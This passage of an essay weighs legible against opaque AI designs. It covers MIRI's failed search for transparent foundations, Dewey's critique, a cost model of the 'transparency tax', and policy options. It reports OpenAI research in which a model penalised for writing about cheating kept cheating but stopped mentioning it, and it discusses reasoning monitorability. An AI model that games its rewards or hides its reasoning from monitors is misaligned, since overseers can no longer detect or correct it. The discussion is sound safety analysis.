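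Neither industry produced a general legible AI, though both had decades and plenty of money. This is only weak evidence against the idea that legible systems just needed protection from competitors, because a bank wants a credit score and an airline wants a plane that flies safely, and neither had any reason to pay for a system that could also write essays. The two cases are better evidence that rules can keep legible systems in use for a long time when those systems are good enough for the job.

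### Why MIRI wanted understood parts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did want a general system, and it chose the transparent route for safety. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected both main schools of AI long before. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote, "Both paradigms are flat wrong." Yudkowsky argued that thought would not appear by itself in a system that shuffled symbols or in a neural network, and that people would have to work hard to program it by hand. As a model, Yudkowsky recommended Copycat, a program that finds analogies by combining many small operations, such as linking two items or grouping several.

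Yudkowsky still held a similar view in 2008. He didn't expect traditional symbolic AI to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. But he also thought the failure of many symbolic programs was no evidence for neural networks, which had also failed to produce it for about 30 years. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky expected some other approach to reach milestones such as mastering Go. That was a mistake, since the program that beat the best Go players in 2016 and 2017 combined neural networks with tree search.

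MIRI's case for understanding didn't depend on that forecast. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) opened *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* with an experiment in which two researchers let a search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits contained no real oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without a computer. A test on a simulated board wouldn't have revealed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

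Soares and Fallenstein concluded that tests aren't enough for a system more capable than its makers. Developers should also know exactly which problem the system is meant to solve, and why they should expect this system to solve it. Their example was chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No computer can do that, but his description let designers of practical programs say what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted to do the same for general intelligence. The example also shows how slow such work can be, because Deep Blue came more than four decades after Shannon's paper.

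In 2015 Soares used a thought experiment to explain MIRI's interest in readable world-models. Suppose somebody has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Solomonoff's method would find programs that predict the computer's sensor readings. But these programs are black boxes with nothing labeled as a carbon atom, so the computer can't identify which predicted future contains the most diamond. It needs a model it can inspect, and the label "carbon atom" has to keep its meaning even after the computer learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares said nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

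Soares expected that a highly reliable system would need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency", but he didn't ask for every part to be legible, and he accepted that the first superintelligent systems might not be human-designed at all. MIRI's supporters also had different ideas about what the theory was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish between a theory for building one agent that its makers understand, as a rival to neural networks, and a theory for predicting how any agent will behave, including an opaque network.

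### A bet that MIRI expected to lose

MIRI responded to the success of machine learning. In 2016 half of its research team turned to aligning machine-learning systems (MIRI 2016). A year later it started a programme that came much closer to building a transparent competitor. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) says the researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, designed to be transparent from the start, that could replace gradient training. They wanted these to be as broadly useful as gradient training, but did not aim to match its efficiency or speed of development. Soares warned that the new methods would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI kept the technical details secret.

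Bensinger later described the programme as a bet. MIRI thought nobody could make deep learning safe enough, so it looked for an alternative. It thought the attempt would probably fail, but that success would be valuable enough to justify trying. This is a reasonable way to choose a project, since even a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth more than a near-certain small improvement. It is harder to know how MIRI judged the odds at the time. The 2018 text is more hopeful and says that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon, but it claims only that the ideas "have a shot", which is consistent with Bensinger's account.

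### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published a sceptical assessment of MIRI's theoretical research in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he doubted whether better theories would help.

Dewey knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. Advanced systems might work too differently for such a theory to describe them, or the theory might be impractical to apply. MIRI's work also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked several computer science professors and its own advisers to review five papers, and they mostly saw little potential in them for reducing the risks of AI. Dewey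 considered whether poor communication could explain the lack of interest, since he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But he had no similar reason to think the AI researchers were mistaken, so he counted their judgement as evidence against the work.

Dewey roughly estimated that if MIRI's theory matured and researchers did little other work on alignment, the theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, and said the lower figure was the one that mattered for decisions. He thought it about 75% likely that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

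This last point was probably the main disagreement. How good a 10% chance of success is depends on whether anything else would work better. Since then, developers have built very capable systems by training them on human writing and human feedback, among other things, so Dewey was right about the general direction that would lead to capability. Whether such training can make much more powerful systems safe is still in dispute. His figures also don't apply directly to MIRI's search for new foundations, which had just begun and was secret.

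### How the bet ended

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient training had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a mistaken theory. He also said progress had been too slow, given how soon general AI might arrive. Some staff still hoped to rescue the work.

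Soares therefore gives some support to both the view that the design didn't work and the view that it was too slow. A prototype that steadily improved but stayed behind neural networks would have been good evidence that the design was too slow. MIRI never described one, and it had already said in 2019 that the concrete results were disappointing. Because the details are secret, nobody outside MIRI can check which view is right. The effort was also small, since MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020.

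MIRI gave up partly because of competition. It had no customers to lose to a rival product, but other people's progress had left it with less time. MIRI (2024) later concluded that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built AI smarter than people. Since 2023 it has put more effort into persuading governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards such AI until people understand it far better.

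### How long a delay the transparency tax would cause

We can estimate how far behind a legible design would be if it worked but cost more. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

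Suppose that a legible system costs *k* times as much as an opaque one with the same ability. Its developer can wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of *k*. After *t* years the cost has fallen by a factor of 13ᵗ, so the wait is

*t* = log *k* / log 13.

A tax of 100 then means a delay of 4.6/2.6, or about 1.8 years. Other estimates have prices falling more slowly, which makes the delays longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall per year.

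| Transparency tax (*k*) | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |

The fall also slows over time. Roodman and Bye report a rate of 75-fold a year when a score first becomes possible and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines smoothly between these values and then stays at 4.7-fold, the delay is about 1.4 years for a tax of 100 and about 2.7 years for a tax of 1,000.

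Whether such a delay is tolerable depends on who has to wait. Even a tax of 2 means a delay of about 100 days, which is enough to lose the race in Kokotajlo's scenario. A company selling a model two or three years behind its rivals would lose most of its customers. But a hospital or a government department might be content with a model as capable as a two-year-old frontier model if it could also understand how the model worked. Competition would therefore keep legible systems with a tax of this size behind the frontier, but they would still have some use.

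### Why the real delay could be different

The calculation assumes the tax stays the same as systems become more capable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Neither design is legible, but the result shows that a weaker design can fall further behind as the target gets harder.

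This may be unusual. The same study found that smaller changes, such as those between older and newer transformers, gave about the same advantage at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to past results, also found little sign that new methods had changed how quickly performance improves with scale. The tax on a legible design may therefore be fairly constant if the design differs only slightly from an ordinary transformer, as Guide Labs reported for its concept layer in small models, but it may not be constant for a very different design. If the tax at the frontier doubled every year, the delay would grow by about three months each year.

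The other assumption is that both designs gain equally from progress. Costs are falling partly because of chips that suit ordinary networks, and sparse networks can't make full use of these chips. Part of the fall may come from shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, and a lower margin on an opaque model doesn't make a legible one cheaper to run. If the opaque design gets 13 times cheaper each year and the legible one only 5 times, the tax grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and a tax of 100 becomes nearly 12,000 after five years.

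The error could also go the other way. Engineers have spent many years making ordinary transformers efficient and very little time on sparse ones, so the sparse ones may have easier improvements left. The 13-fold figure applies to using models, not training them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, derives it from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and costs may fall more slowly for open-ended work. The formula can't be applied to a system like Cyc, because no known amount of computing would bring it up to the level of a frontier model.

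### What developers would pay for readable reasoning

A less demanding kind of transparency shows how developers think about such tradeoffs. Many frontier models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. This doesn't make the models legible, because the written reasoning can leave out what produced the answer. But developers got this written reasoning with almost no extra effort when they trained models to reason in words, so keeping it should require fairly little sacrifice.

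Developers could lose readable reasoning in at least two ways. They could train models to reason in lists of numbers, which can hold more information than words, as researchers at Meta tried in 2024. They could also spoil the written reasoning by trying to improve it. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model penalised for writing about cheating went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. They concluded that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the reasoning alone even when training it directly would make the model look better.

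In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release them. They didn't say how much performance a developer should be willing to give up for easier monitoring. In December OpenAI researchers reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but the model uses more computing.

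Developers have said that some loss would be worth accepting, at least in principle. These were mostly recommendations, and developers gave up little by making them while readable reasoning was also the method that worked best. Following them would be harder if a competitor's model did much better with reasoning that nobody could read. Even developers who still followed them then would be accepting a far smaller penalty than the 100-fold one for sparse models.

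### What rules and agreements could change

If one company accepts a transparency tax of 2 by itself, its customers can move to a cheaper rival. A rule that applied to every developer would prevent rivals from gaining an advantage by refusing the tax, although customers would pay more or wait longer. American law on credit decisions works roughly like this, since every lender has to give reasons.

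Such a rule would have to cover all the serious competitors, including those in other countries, and define legibility. A loose definition might allow a concept layer like Steerling's, which adds little overhead but leaves nearly all of the computation opaque. If a stricter definition required developers to trace every important circuit, the rule would in practice ban frontier models, because nobody can do this for them. Narrower agreements would be easier to write. Developers could promise not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning and not to replace the words with numbers, and outside auditors could check the training records.

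A halt like the one MIRI wants would give researchers time to work on legible designs. But governments can't use the table of delays to work out how long a halt would have to last, because much of the fall in costs comes from the development they would be stopping. A halt also wouldn't help much with a design that fails for reasons other than lack of time.

Governments could also pay for legible systems without restricting anyone else. A public laboratory doesn't have to sell its model, so it could accept a delay of two or three years that would ruin a company. It could order chips for sparse networks before a commercial market for them existed. Even if such chips now cost several times Hooker's estimate of $30–80 million, that would be less than Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.
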